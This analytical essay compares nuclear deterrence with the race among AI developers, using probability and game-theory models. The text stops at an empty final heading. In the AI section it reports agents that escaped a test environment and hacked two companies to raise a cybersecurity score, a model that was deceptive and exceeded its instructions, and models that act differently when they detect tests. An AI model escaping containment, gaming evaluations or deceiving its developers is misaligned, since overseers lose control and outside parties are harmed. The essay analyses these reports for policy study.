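In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but it could not decide whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake. Both governments have been careful to claim roughly that exception, which suggests that they think world opinion matters, though perhaps only for public relations.

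Tannenwald's three influences should also be weaker in North Korea than in the United States. Kim Jong Un has no voters, and his convictions are unknown. Foreign disapproval can hurt him little more than it already has, unless it comes from China or Russia. Pakistan depends on Chinese weapons, Gulf money and international loans, so losing its reputation would hurt it much more. Neither country has turned down a clear opportunity to use nuclear weapons safely and to its advantage, so their restraint so far isn't evidence that they share the norm.

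### Russian threats over Ukraine

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia's war there resembles the cases that first puzzled Tannenwald. When Vladimir Putin invaded in February 2022, he warned other countries of terrible consequences if they interfered, and three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. That September, with his army retreating in the northeast, he promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and said he wasn't bluffing. He then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. In November his troops abandoned Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, but he did not use a nuclear weapon. William Burns, then the CIA director, later said that the risk of nuclear use that autumn had been genuine.

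Several kinds of self-interest could account for Putin's restraint. Washington had privately warned him of catastrophic consequences, so he faced deterrence even though Ukraine could not retaliate in kind. Ukrainian troops were too spread out to make good nuclear targets. Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and Russia badly needed trade with China. There is no sign that Putin thought nuclear use was wrong. Xi's statement and a similar one by the G20 leaders fit Paul's theory well, because they gave Putin more to lose by breaking the tradition just when it looked most likely to break.

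The stigma on nuclear threats has probably weakened. Western governments delayed sending tanks and long-range missiles to Ukraine partly because they feared escalation, so other nuclear states may conclude that threats work. In November 2024 Russia also widened its official conditions for nuclear use to cover some conventional attacks by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one. Paul warned in 2010 that similar new conditions in American, British, French and Russian policy would undermine the tradition of non-use.

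### "I don't need it"

In October and November 2026, speculation spread that the United States might use a nuclear weapon against Iran. President Trump ruled it out, saying, "I don't need it."

Trump's answer is practical on its face, since it depends on the military situation. Sununu's answer in 1991 was about what kind of country the United States was, and it would have applied however the war went. Tannenwald could reply that a president doesn't usually explain why he won't use an ordinary bomb, so Trump was still treating nuclear weapons as different. But a leader who worried only about fallout, allies or precedent would treat them that way too. A few words to the public are also poor evidence of private belief. Trump may have moral objections that he chose not to mention, and officials who talk about morality may be thinking of their allies.

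The remark is therefore better evidence for a tradition than for a taboo, and it offers limited reassurance. Iran's tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, reportedly too deep for American conventional bombs, are the kind of target on which about half of the Americans surveyed in 2013 preferred a nuclear strike. Conventional bombs might still seal the entrances. If they failed to, a president whose only stated objection was that he didn't need a nuclear weapon would no longer have that reason not to use one.

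## How does the danger change as the number of nuclear-armed states rises?

Nuclear weapons stay unused only if every hostile pair of nuclear states avoids nuclear war. Even if deterrence works well in individual rivalries, such as those between India and Pakistan and between the United States and North Korea, it could still fail somewhere if there were enough of them.

### Counting pairs

A group of n states contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Two states make one pair, nine make 36 and fifteen would make 105. Going from nine nuclear states to fifteen would therefore raise the number of states by two thirds but nearly triple the number of pairs.

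If each of m hostile pairs has the same chance q of fighting a nuclear war in any one year, and no pair affects the others, the chance of at least one nuclear war in T years is 1 − (1 − q)^(mT). The table uses a T of 50 years and two values of q, both invented for illustration because nobody knows the real one.

| Hostile pairs | Chance of nuclear war in 50 years if q is 0.1% | If q is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
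| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 3% |
| 36 | 83% | 16% |
| 105 | 99.5% | 41% |

The lower rows overstate the danger, because most pairs of nuclear states are not enemies. Nobody expects Britain to fight France, or India to fight Israel. A strict list of today's hostile pairs might have about six, including the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan and China. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs, but only the pairs with its enemies would be hostile. A South Korean bomb would add one or two hostile pairs, and an Iranian bomb would add two, with Israel and the United States. If Saudi Arabia then built a bomb to match Iran's, that would add at least one more.

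The formula also leaves out nuclear attacks on states without nuclear weapons, the only kind that has happened. An Iranian bomb would create new nuclear rivalries, but it might also make an American or Israeli nuclear strike on Iran less likely.

Some hostile pairs are also more dangerous than others. When the risks are small, the total risk is roughly the sum of each pair's risk, so one pair with a yearly risk of 1 percent adds as much as ten pairs at 0.1 percent. If India and Pakistan are that one pair, easing tensions between them would do more good than keeping several cautious states from getting the bomb.

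The risks may also be linked. A war over Taiwan could set off crises in Korea and on the Chinese–Indian border. If all six pairs always went to war in the same year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years would fall from 26 percent to 5 percent, but that war would involve all six pairs.

The optimists' main objection is that q, the yearly risk per hostile pair, may fall as the weapons spread, because new nuclear states may learn caution and an attacker has more possible retaliators to worry about. This would lower the total yearly risk, which is roughly m × q, only if q shrank by a larger factor than m, the number of hostile pairs, grew. If m rose from six to nine, q would have to drop by a third to keep the total from rising.

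*Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) makes the same point about individual states. Even if each state becomes less likely to start a nuclear war as others arm, the effect on the total risk depends on how much less likely. If the number of nuclear-armed states rose from nine to ten, each state's chance of starting one would have to fall by 10 percent for the total to stay the same. Neither Waltz nor his critics offer a number that could settle whether it would fall that much.

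The number of nuclear-armed states will probably not jump soon. More than thirty states started nuclear weapons programs, but only ten acquired the bomb, according to *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Gibbons, Herzog and colleagues, 2023).

### What 81 years without nuclear use can tell us

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if something has not happened in N tries, its chance per try is probably below 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war for 81 years, so the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. If the risk had been that high all along, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance of 81 years without nuclear use.

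A steady annual risk of 3.7 percent would make nuclear use in the next fifty years about 85 percent likely. But 81 years without nuclear use is also what one would expect if the risk were close to zero.

The rule assumes that the risk stayed constant, and it almost certainly didn't. The United States had the only bombs until 1949, and there have been nine nuclear states only since 2006. Twenty years with nine states and no nuclear attack give an upper limit of about 15 percent on the annual risk. There have never been fifteen nuclear states, so the rule can't give a limit for that number.

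Counting by pairs gives a similar answer. The five most quarrelsome nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data had accumulated 193 pair-years by 2010 and about 270 by now, without nuclear use. That puts the upper limit at about 1.1 percent per pair per year, eleven times the higher value of q in the table. With six such pairs, the chance of nuclear war over fifty years would be 96 percent at that limit, compared with 26 percent at the table's higher value. The record is consistent with both rates.

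Close calls offer more data, but using them requires some guesswork. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts from a 25 percent chance of the Cuban missile crisis becoming a nuclear war and a 4 percent chance each year of another crisis as severe. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 percent. The quiet decades since then are consistent with that figure, but also with much lower ones. If the chance of war in such a crisis were 1 percent instead of 25, the yearly risk would be only 0.04 percent.

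*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refers to a list of 42 nuclear close calls. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of all 42 ending safely would have been only about 12 percent. At 1 percent each, it would have been 66 percent. This suggests the average close call was less dangerous than it sounds, although some were surely much worse than others.

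### Luck and survivor bias

Benoît Pelopidas thinks that scholars have given deterrence too much credit for these safe endings. His *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) uses unpublished material about the Cuban missile crisis to challenge the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into restraint. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Union summary of his later research, his team studied incidents in which technical failures or breaches of procedure averted catastrophe. The false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet duty officer ignored his instructions, seems to be one such incident.

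Luck in past crises matters because it may not carry over to new nuclear states. If fear of retaliation ended a crisis safely, the same fear should work on the next government in the same position. But a crisis that ended safely because an officer disobeyed could end differently with another officer in charge.

Still, Kalanyos found in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a study of the 1983 war scare, that lucky escapes can lead to more risk-averse decisions. Bell and Miller argued that leaders tend to mistake luck for skill. Both can be right, since leaders have to recognize that they were lucky before they can learn from it.

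A further difficulty is survivor bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. Pelopidas (2020) argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* that research on nuclear weapons has suffered from it. In the extreme case, a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back over the years since 1945 would find no such war, however high the risk had been.

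How much this matters depends on the size of the war. If India and Pakistan had exchanged a few warheads in 2002, most of humanity would have survived and the count would have restarted from zero. The absence of small nuclear wars is therefore real evidence that they are fairly rare, but the absence of a civilization-ending war is much weaker evidence that such wars are rare. Because a small war could grow into a large one, evidence that small wars are rare also gives some reassurance about large ones.

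### How a third state changes a rivalry

Treating rivalries as separate pairs ignores how a third state can affect the other two. The number of groups of three grows even faster than the number of pairs, from 84 with nine states to 455 with fifteen, although most of these groups, like most pairs, are harmless. Payne (2022), in *Multilateral Deterrence*, argues that each new party multiplies the uncertainties of deterrence instead of merely adding to them.

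Scholars have long disagreed about whether more powers make the world more stable. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability*, a 1966 article by Ciro Zoppo, contrasts two views. Traditional theory held that several great powers balancing one another were more stable than two, while arms-control theorists thought that each new independent nuclear power threatened stability. Waltz agreed with neither. He thought two great powers were safer than several, but he welcomed more nuclear states because a small arsenal would not make a weak country a great power. Cimbala objects that a theory based on two nuclear superpowers can't simply be extended to many nuclear rivals, because realists themselves consider systems of several powers more prone to war.

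The fullest recent analysis is by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, in a chapter of the 2022 book edited by Narang and Sagan. She points out that six states already had nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but that the smaller ones leaned toward one superpower or the other for nearly all of the Cold War. Now the United States, Russia and China compete as independent great powers, while India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel pursue their own aims.

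A third nuclear power gives the other two another reason not to fight. In Talmadge's example, two states begin a war with 25 weapons each, and one "wins" with ten left to its enemy's two. A third state that stayed out still has 25, more than twice their combined total, and may be able to coerce both. A government that foresees this should be less willing to start the war.

American planners foresaw that a war with the Soviet Union could leave China as the dominant nuclear power. That fear might have discouraged them from going to war, but it also led them to consider widening one. Documents from 1972 discuss an option to strike China during a war with the Soviet Union, though China would not have been fighting, to keep it from becoming dominant.

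A rise in the number of nuclear-armed states can also drive up the number of weapons. Soviet arms negotiators wanted extra warheads in reserve because of China, even when the Chinese arsenal was tiny. If three states each insisted on matching the other two combined, they could never all be satisfied, because A = B + C and B = A + C are both true only if C has no weapons. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* expects China's rise to near parity with the United States and Russia to increase the risk of an arms race. Waltz would answer that the same fifty surviving missiles can threaten every enemy at once, but the superpowers never limited themselves to so small a force.

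### From Washington to Islamabad

A build-up against one rival can alarm another, and the effect may spread to several countries. Talmadge describes a chain in which China improves its forces because the United States can threaten them and will not formally accept mutual vulnerability. China's improvements worry India, India's response worries Pakistan, and Pakistan's response gives India a reason to do more. The effects then travel back up the chain, because China has to consider India's new weapons and the United States has to consider China's.

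A simple model shows how much the number of nuclear-armed states could matter. In it, each state adds one warhead for every two that each rival adds, and the United States starts by adding 100 for reasons of its own.

| State | Total added if only the United States and China respond | Total added if all four respond |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 133 | 160 |
| China | 67 | 120 |
| India | 0 | 80 |
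| Pakistan | 0 | 40 |

India and Pakistan add 120 warheads of their own and cause China to add nearly twice as many as it otherwise would. The United States also ends up with more, although it has no quarrel with India.

In practice, the chain reaction has been much weaker, at least in warhead numbers. Between January 2022 and January 2026, SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads rose from 350 to 620, while India's rose only from 160 to 190 and Pakistan's from 165 to 170. The American stockpile hardly changed, so China was not responding to more American warheads, though it may have been responding to better ones or to missile defenses. India has also responded in ways that don't show up in the totals. In 2024, it tested a long-range missile carrying several warheads.

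Alliances can have the same effect. The United States has placed missile defenses in East Asia that it says are for stopping North Korean missiles. Many Chinese analysts suspect that they are also meant to stop the few Chinese missiles that might survive an American first strike. Even if the analysts are wrong about American intentions, China has to plan for what the defenses could do, so a North Korean build-up can lead to a Chinese one.

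### Misread signals and misplaced blame

When there are only two nuclear rivals, each can usually assume that the other's preparations are aimed at it, but with three that assumption may be wrong. If China readied its missiles during a crisis with the United States, India might ready its own as a precaution. China could then suspect that India and the United States were acting together. It might also hesitate to end its alert against the United States if doing so left it exposed to India.

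Something like this happened in the autumn of 1969, when Mao feared a Soviet nuclear strike and Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to pressure Moscow over Vietnam. The Soviets had sounded out American officials about attacking China. The Americans discouraged it, but Chinese leaders knew only about the Soviet approach. They concluded that Washington supported an attack and meant to join the war late, on the winning side.

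Nixon's signal also seems to have been misread. The Soviet ambassador offered nothing new on Vietnam but warned the Americans not to use China against Moscow. Talmadge thinks the Soviets may have taken the alert as a warning to leave China alone. When Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, learned that Chinese forces were on alert, he did not know whether they were reacting to the American alert or to a Soviet response to it. China was reacting to its own crisis with Moscow.

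The confusion did no harm, and it may have helped if the American alert made Soviet leaders more cautious about China. Soviet records on this remain closed. But China never detected the alert. If it had, its leaders would probably have thought it confirmed their fears. A government is less likely to miss such an alert today because of commercial satellites and social media.

A state might also retaliate against the wrong enemy. Time's *Nuclear Proliferation*, a magazine essay from the 1960s, describes a scenario in which the United States and the Soviet Union destroy each other because each blames the other for an attack. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party provokes between two others. American and Russian satellites can now trace most missile launches, so the danger is greater with cyberattacks and with states that lack such satellites. A nuclear-armed Saudi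 Arabia might not be able to tell an Iranian cyberattack on its command system from an Israeli one. After drones and missiles struck the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq in 2019, confusion persisted over who had launched them.

### An experiment with spreading weapons

Brody (1963), in *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, ran an experiment using the Inter-Nation Simulation. People made the decisions and a set of rules determined the consequences, which Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, calls a man-machine simulation. In seventeen runs, high school students governed seven imaginary countries divided into two blocs, each led by a nuclear power. Partway through, the other countries acquired nuclear weapons.

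The blocs then loosened. Countries felt less threatened by the opposing bloc but more threatened by members of their own, and smaller countries depended less on their bloc's leader. In the formula, q fell for pairs of old enemies, but some pairs of former allies now counted as hostile. The experiment doesn't show which effect was larger, and the students taking part did not face real destruction.

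Events since then have only partly matched the results. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first nuclear test, but Britain stayed close to the United States. China broke with the Soviet Union before it tested a bomb, so China's nuclear weapons can't have caused the quarrel.

### Better, then worse

Talmadge concludes that "more may be somewhat better, until it is much worse." Fear of retaliation already gives nuclear states strong reasons not to start a war, so additional nuclear states can deter them only a little more. But more rivals create new ways to blunder into a crisis and new reasons to build weapons. Larger arsenals bring more chances of an accident. They are also harder to limit by treaty, because no state wants to cut its weapons under a deal with one enemy while another keeps building.

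The argument is persuasive about which way the risk changes but not about how much. Even if deterrence is already strong, a small improvement could outweigh several new dangers if most of the remaining risk comes from deliberate attacks. It would help much less if most of that risk comes from misunderstanding, as she believes. Her main historical example also ended peacefully, and she acknowledges that a world of many independent nuclear rivals has never existed, so its effects are hard to predict.

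She doesn't say at what number "somewhat better" turns into "much worse," and there may be no such number. Much of what worries her depends on how many nuclear states act as independent rivals and how strong they are. The number of nuclear states has stayed at nine while China's arsenal has grown by more than three quarters since 2022 and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads has lapsed.

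## Could a shared risk of catastrophe restrain many competing AI developers?

Several companies are competing to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of their leaders warn that they could lose control of such a system, with catastrophic results. The catastrophe would harm every competitor, including the one that caused it. Optimists hope this shared risk will make developers careful, as fear of retaliation seems to have made nuclear states careful.

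### The argument from self-interest

Even a selfish developer should want to avoid building an AI system that would kill or ruin it. In some respects, this shared risk should restrain developers better than deterrence restrains nuclear-armed states, because a developer that loses control of its AI suffers whether or not anybody decides to punish it. Deterrence, by contrast, requires Pakistan to convince India that it would retaliate, and to have missiles that would survive an Indian attack.

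The nuclear arms race is poor evidence that developers would knowingly build an AI that escapes control, though pessimists often cite it because the superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons despite the danger. The first country to get the bomb could use it without being harmed, as the United States did in 1945, and this advantage drove its rivals to catch up. An AI that escapes control gives its builder no such advantage.

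This reply works only if developers expect to lose control. They expect useful products and accept some chance of disaster. A system with a 95 percent chance of giving its owner a commanding lead and a 5 percent chance of ruining everyone may tempt a company much as the bomb tempted governments. The Cold War also showed that governments will take grave risks, to themselves and everyone else, for strategic reasons.

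Fear of catastrophe can even be a reason to build AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he helped found it because he thought a careful company could make the whole industry safer. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Still, any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can conclude that staying out of the race would increase the danger, and if they all conclude this, the shared risk keeps them all competing.

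### Everyone has to hold back

Suppose each developer has a 90 percent chance of holding back from a dangerous step, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 81 percent with two developers, 59 percent with five, and 35 percent with ten. For ten developers to have a 90 percent chance of all holding back, each would need about a 99 percent chance of doing so.

It matters a great deal whether developers make their decisions independently. If the same test result or accident frightened every developer, they might hold back together 90 percent of the time, however many there were, but they could also all be wrong at the same time.

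A problem would remain even if no developer cared about winning and each wanted only what is best for humanity. Suppose each developer makes its own estimate of whether a certain step would do more good than harm. Any one of them can take the step alone, so it happens whenever the most optimistic developer approves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such a group acts more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much.

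For example, suppose the step has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly approve the step about 16 percent of the time. With five developers, at least one would approve it 58 percent of the time, and with ten, 82 percent. If the ten acted only on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly approve it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

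Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which each member of a group gives weight to what the others think. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. Lone scientists and dissidents have often been right when the majority was wrong. The objection is good where people can recover from a mistake and copy a success, but much weaker for a step that could ruin everyone.

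### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams of AI developers who want to win. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

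In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival with a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, the teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, µ and e both equal 1, and both teams start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are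 both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The general formula here is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Each team expects to win only one time in five, so it loses less by making its own victory more dangerous.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ equal to 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
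|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Knowing about capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. The case for pooling estimates still holds, because developers would be sharing what they know about the dangers rather than how far along they are.

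More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, the winner of a crowded race is likely to be very capable and so to feel little pressure to take risks. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

The model is too simple to forecast what will happen. It includes only a single decisive race and leaves out agreements, governments and early accidents that could serve as warnings. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Amodei disputes this with his idea of a "Race to the Top." He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

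If safety restored half of the speed it takes away, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling µ. With maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk would fall from 50 percent to zero for two teams, but only from 80 to 60 percent for five. Amodei's mechanism may therefore be real but too weak to restrain many competing developers.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this fits AI depends on how likely developers think a catastrophe is.

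Suppose a developer gains 10 if it wins, loses 10 if a rival wins and loses 40 in a catastrophe. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows a developer's average result.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pause | 0 | −13 |
| 10% | Build | +5 | −4 |
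| 30% | Pause | 0 | −19 |
| 30% | Build | −5 | −12 |

At 10 percent, building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, the developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone helps. The game changes from the first kind to the second at 20 percent with these numbers, and at 1 percent if a catastrophe is worth −990.

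The difference matters because an agreement to pause needs no punishment to hold in a stag hunt. Each developer wants to keep it as long as it trusts the others to keep it. But trust gets harder as the number of developers grows. At a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, a developer should pause only if it is at least 58 percent sure that no rival will build. If each rival pauses with probability 0.9, the developer can be 90 percent sure with one rival and 66 percent sure with four, but only 39 percent sure with nine. It would pause in the first two cases and build in the third. (This treats any broken pause as a race against a single rival.)

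The table leaves out the extra danger from haste. If a developer working alone ran a 10 percent risk of catastrophe but a race raised that risk above about 33 percent, even the loser would do better to drop out and let its rival win.

A much gloomier commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States and China will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they share the danger but only the winner gets the prize. This reasoning is faulty as it stands, since a government that is destroyed loses just as much whether or not others are destroyed too. It becomes sound only if losing the race seems almost as bad as a catastrophe, which is the high-enmity case in the 2013 model. Amodei himself rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

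### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a developer will slow itself down. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. The agents then broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It promised to slow Astra's development, as its safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

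OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on the company's latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

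These steps took time and computing power while rivals could keep working. But OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to act, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. The delay was also short, since the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11 and followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

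Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," which fits Cohen's theory that leaders become cautious after being frightened themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it. If Cohen is right, leaders who did not go through the incident will find that hard.

Public calls for restraint are weaker evidence because they require little sacrifice. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they did not commit any company to slowing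 down.

Such a statement would achieve nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help in a stag hunt, where each developer needs to know that the others also want to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, after Amodei called for slower progress, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their quick agreement suggests that developers' decisions are not independent, at least when they are only making statements.

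Anthropic and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might have protected its lead. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. These motives don't show that Amodei or Altman was insincere, but executives who didn't fear catastrophe might have said the same things.

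Amodei did commit Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The company gives up some secrecy and exposes itself to criticism by doing so, though this need not slow its research much. The step may still be valuable, because evaluators inside every company could tell each developer whether its rivals were keeping an agreement. The other two steps in his plan, common limits among companies in democratic countries and a global agreement, depend on other companies and governments. By his own account, Anthropic has also at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

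On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson credits OpenAI for giving up whatever the model would have earned that autumn, but argues that a private company should not be the one making such decisions.

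But few customers want an assistant that lies to them and opens their apps without permission, so a company worried only about sales might have made the same choice. A company also gives up less by canceling one version if an improved one can soon replace it. The timing may have helped OpenAI too, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

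Some restraint came from the government. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. That is little evidence of whether self-interest restrains developers, but it shows that one government could slow a company without waiting for its rivals to agree.

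OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not yet set the first level or define what would count as passing the check, so a developer that held back could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same.

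## Where does the comparison between nuclear states and AI developers fail?

| | Nuclear-armed states | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nine governments | A few leading companies, and the governments that could regulate or back them |
| Dangerous act | Firing a nuclear weapon | Training, testing or releasing an AI system that escapes its developer's control |
| Who suffers | The target, and the attacker if the target retaliates | Potentially everyone, including developers that held back |
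| How certain the harm is | Certain, and visible to all since 1945 | Disputed, even among experts |
| What restraint costs | Little, since an unused weapon still deters | Revenue, investment and perhaps the lead |
| Who can observe the act | Any state with good sensors, usually within minutes | Often only the developer |

Most of these differences make restraint harder for AI developers than for nuclear states, though a few make it easier.

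### Holding back protects a developer less

A nuclear state that attacks nobody avoids the risk of retaliation, however many nuclear states there are, though its enemies may still strike first. An AI developer that stops work removes only its own share of the danger. If ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent, and a developer that quits still faces a risk of almost 17 percent. If there were only two developers, one quitting would halve the risk, from about 4 percent to 2.

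One careless developer can undo the caution of all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. The people running several of these projects dismissed safety concerns.

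Few of those 72 projects could have competed with the leading companies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware. This keeps the number of dangerous developers low for now, much as the difficulty of making bomb material limited the number of nuclear states. A small group can reach an agreement more easily, which favors restraint. Bomb material has never become widely available, but Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, on widely available hardware.

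### Experts disagree about the harm

In the earlier example of a province worth 10 and a loss of 1,000, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent should deter an attack, so officials can put that chance anywhere from 10 to 90 percent and still make the same decision.

Estimates of the risk from AI fall on both sides of any such threshold. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. If the stakes were the same as in the example, the logic of deterrence, correctly applied, would give someone with Hubinger's estimate a reason to stop and someone who put the risk at half a percent a reason to go ahead.

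Hiroshima quickly settled arguments about nuclear weapons by showing everyone what they did. Even a very powerful AI might take years to have comparable effects, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. Until then, many policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect.

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear states in that their failures can be small. Sagan complained that states could learn from a failure of deterrence only by having a nuclear war. A company whose AI breaks into another firm's computers can investigate, fix the fault and carry on. But small failures help prevent a large one only if they resemble it. Advanced models can often distinguish tests from real use and sometimes behave differently in tests, so a model might pass every test and still be dangerous in use.

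### An unused AI earns nothing

A warhead deters attack without being fired, so a nuclear state gives up little by not using it. An AI system earns money only when people use it, so a developer that withholds one loses revenue for as long as it waits, and its investors can see the loss.

Building AI is also dangerous in itself. OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026 during testing, before any release. Nuclear self-restraint is roughly a promise to build the weapon but never use it, and a similar promise about AI would not have prevented the escape.

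A developer that pauses is more like Japan, which never built a bomb, than like Truman, who had bombs and didn't use them in Korea. The record of nonproliferation is therefore a better comparison than the record of non-use. Most states that started weapons programs never finished them, but those states faced inspections, pressure from allies and, in a few cases, air raids. AI developers face nothing as strong. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are weak evidence about whether companies would hold back without such pressure.

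### Companies answer to investors, customers and courts

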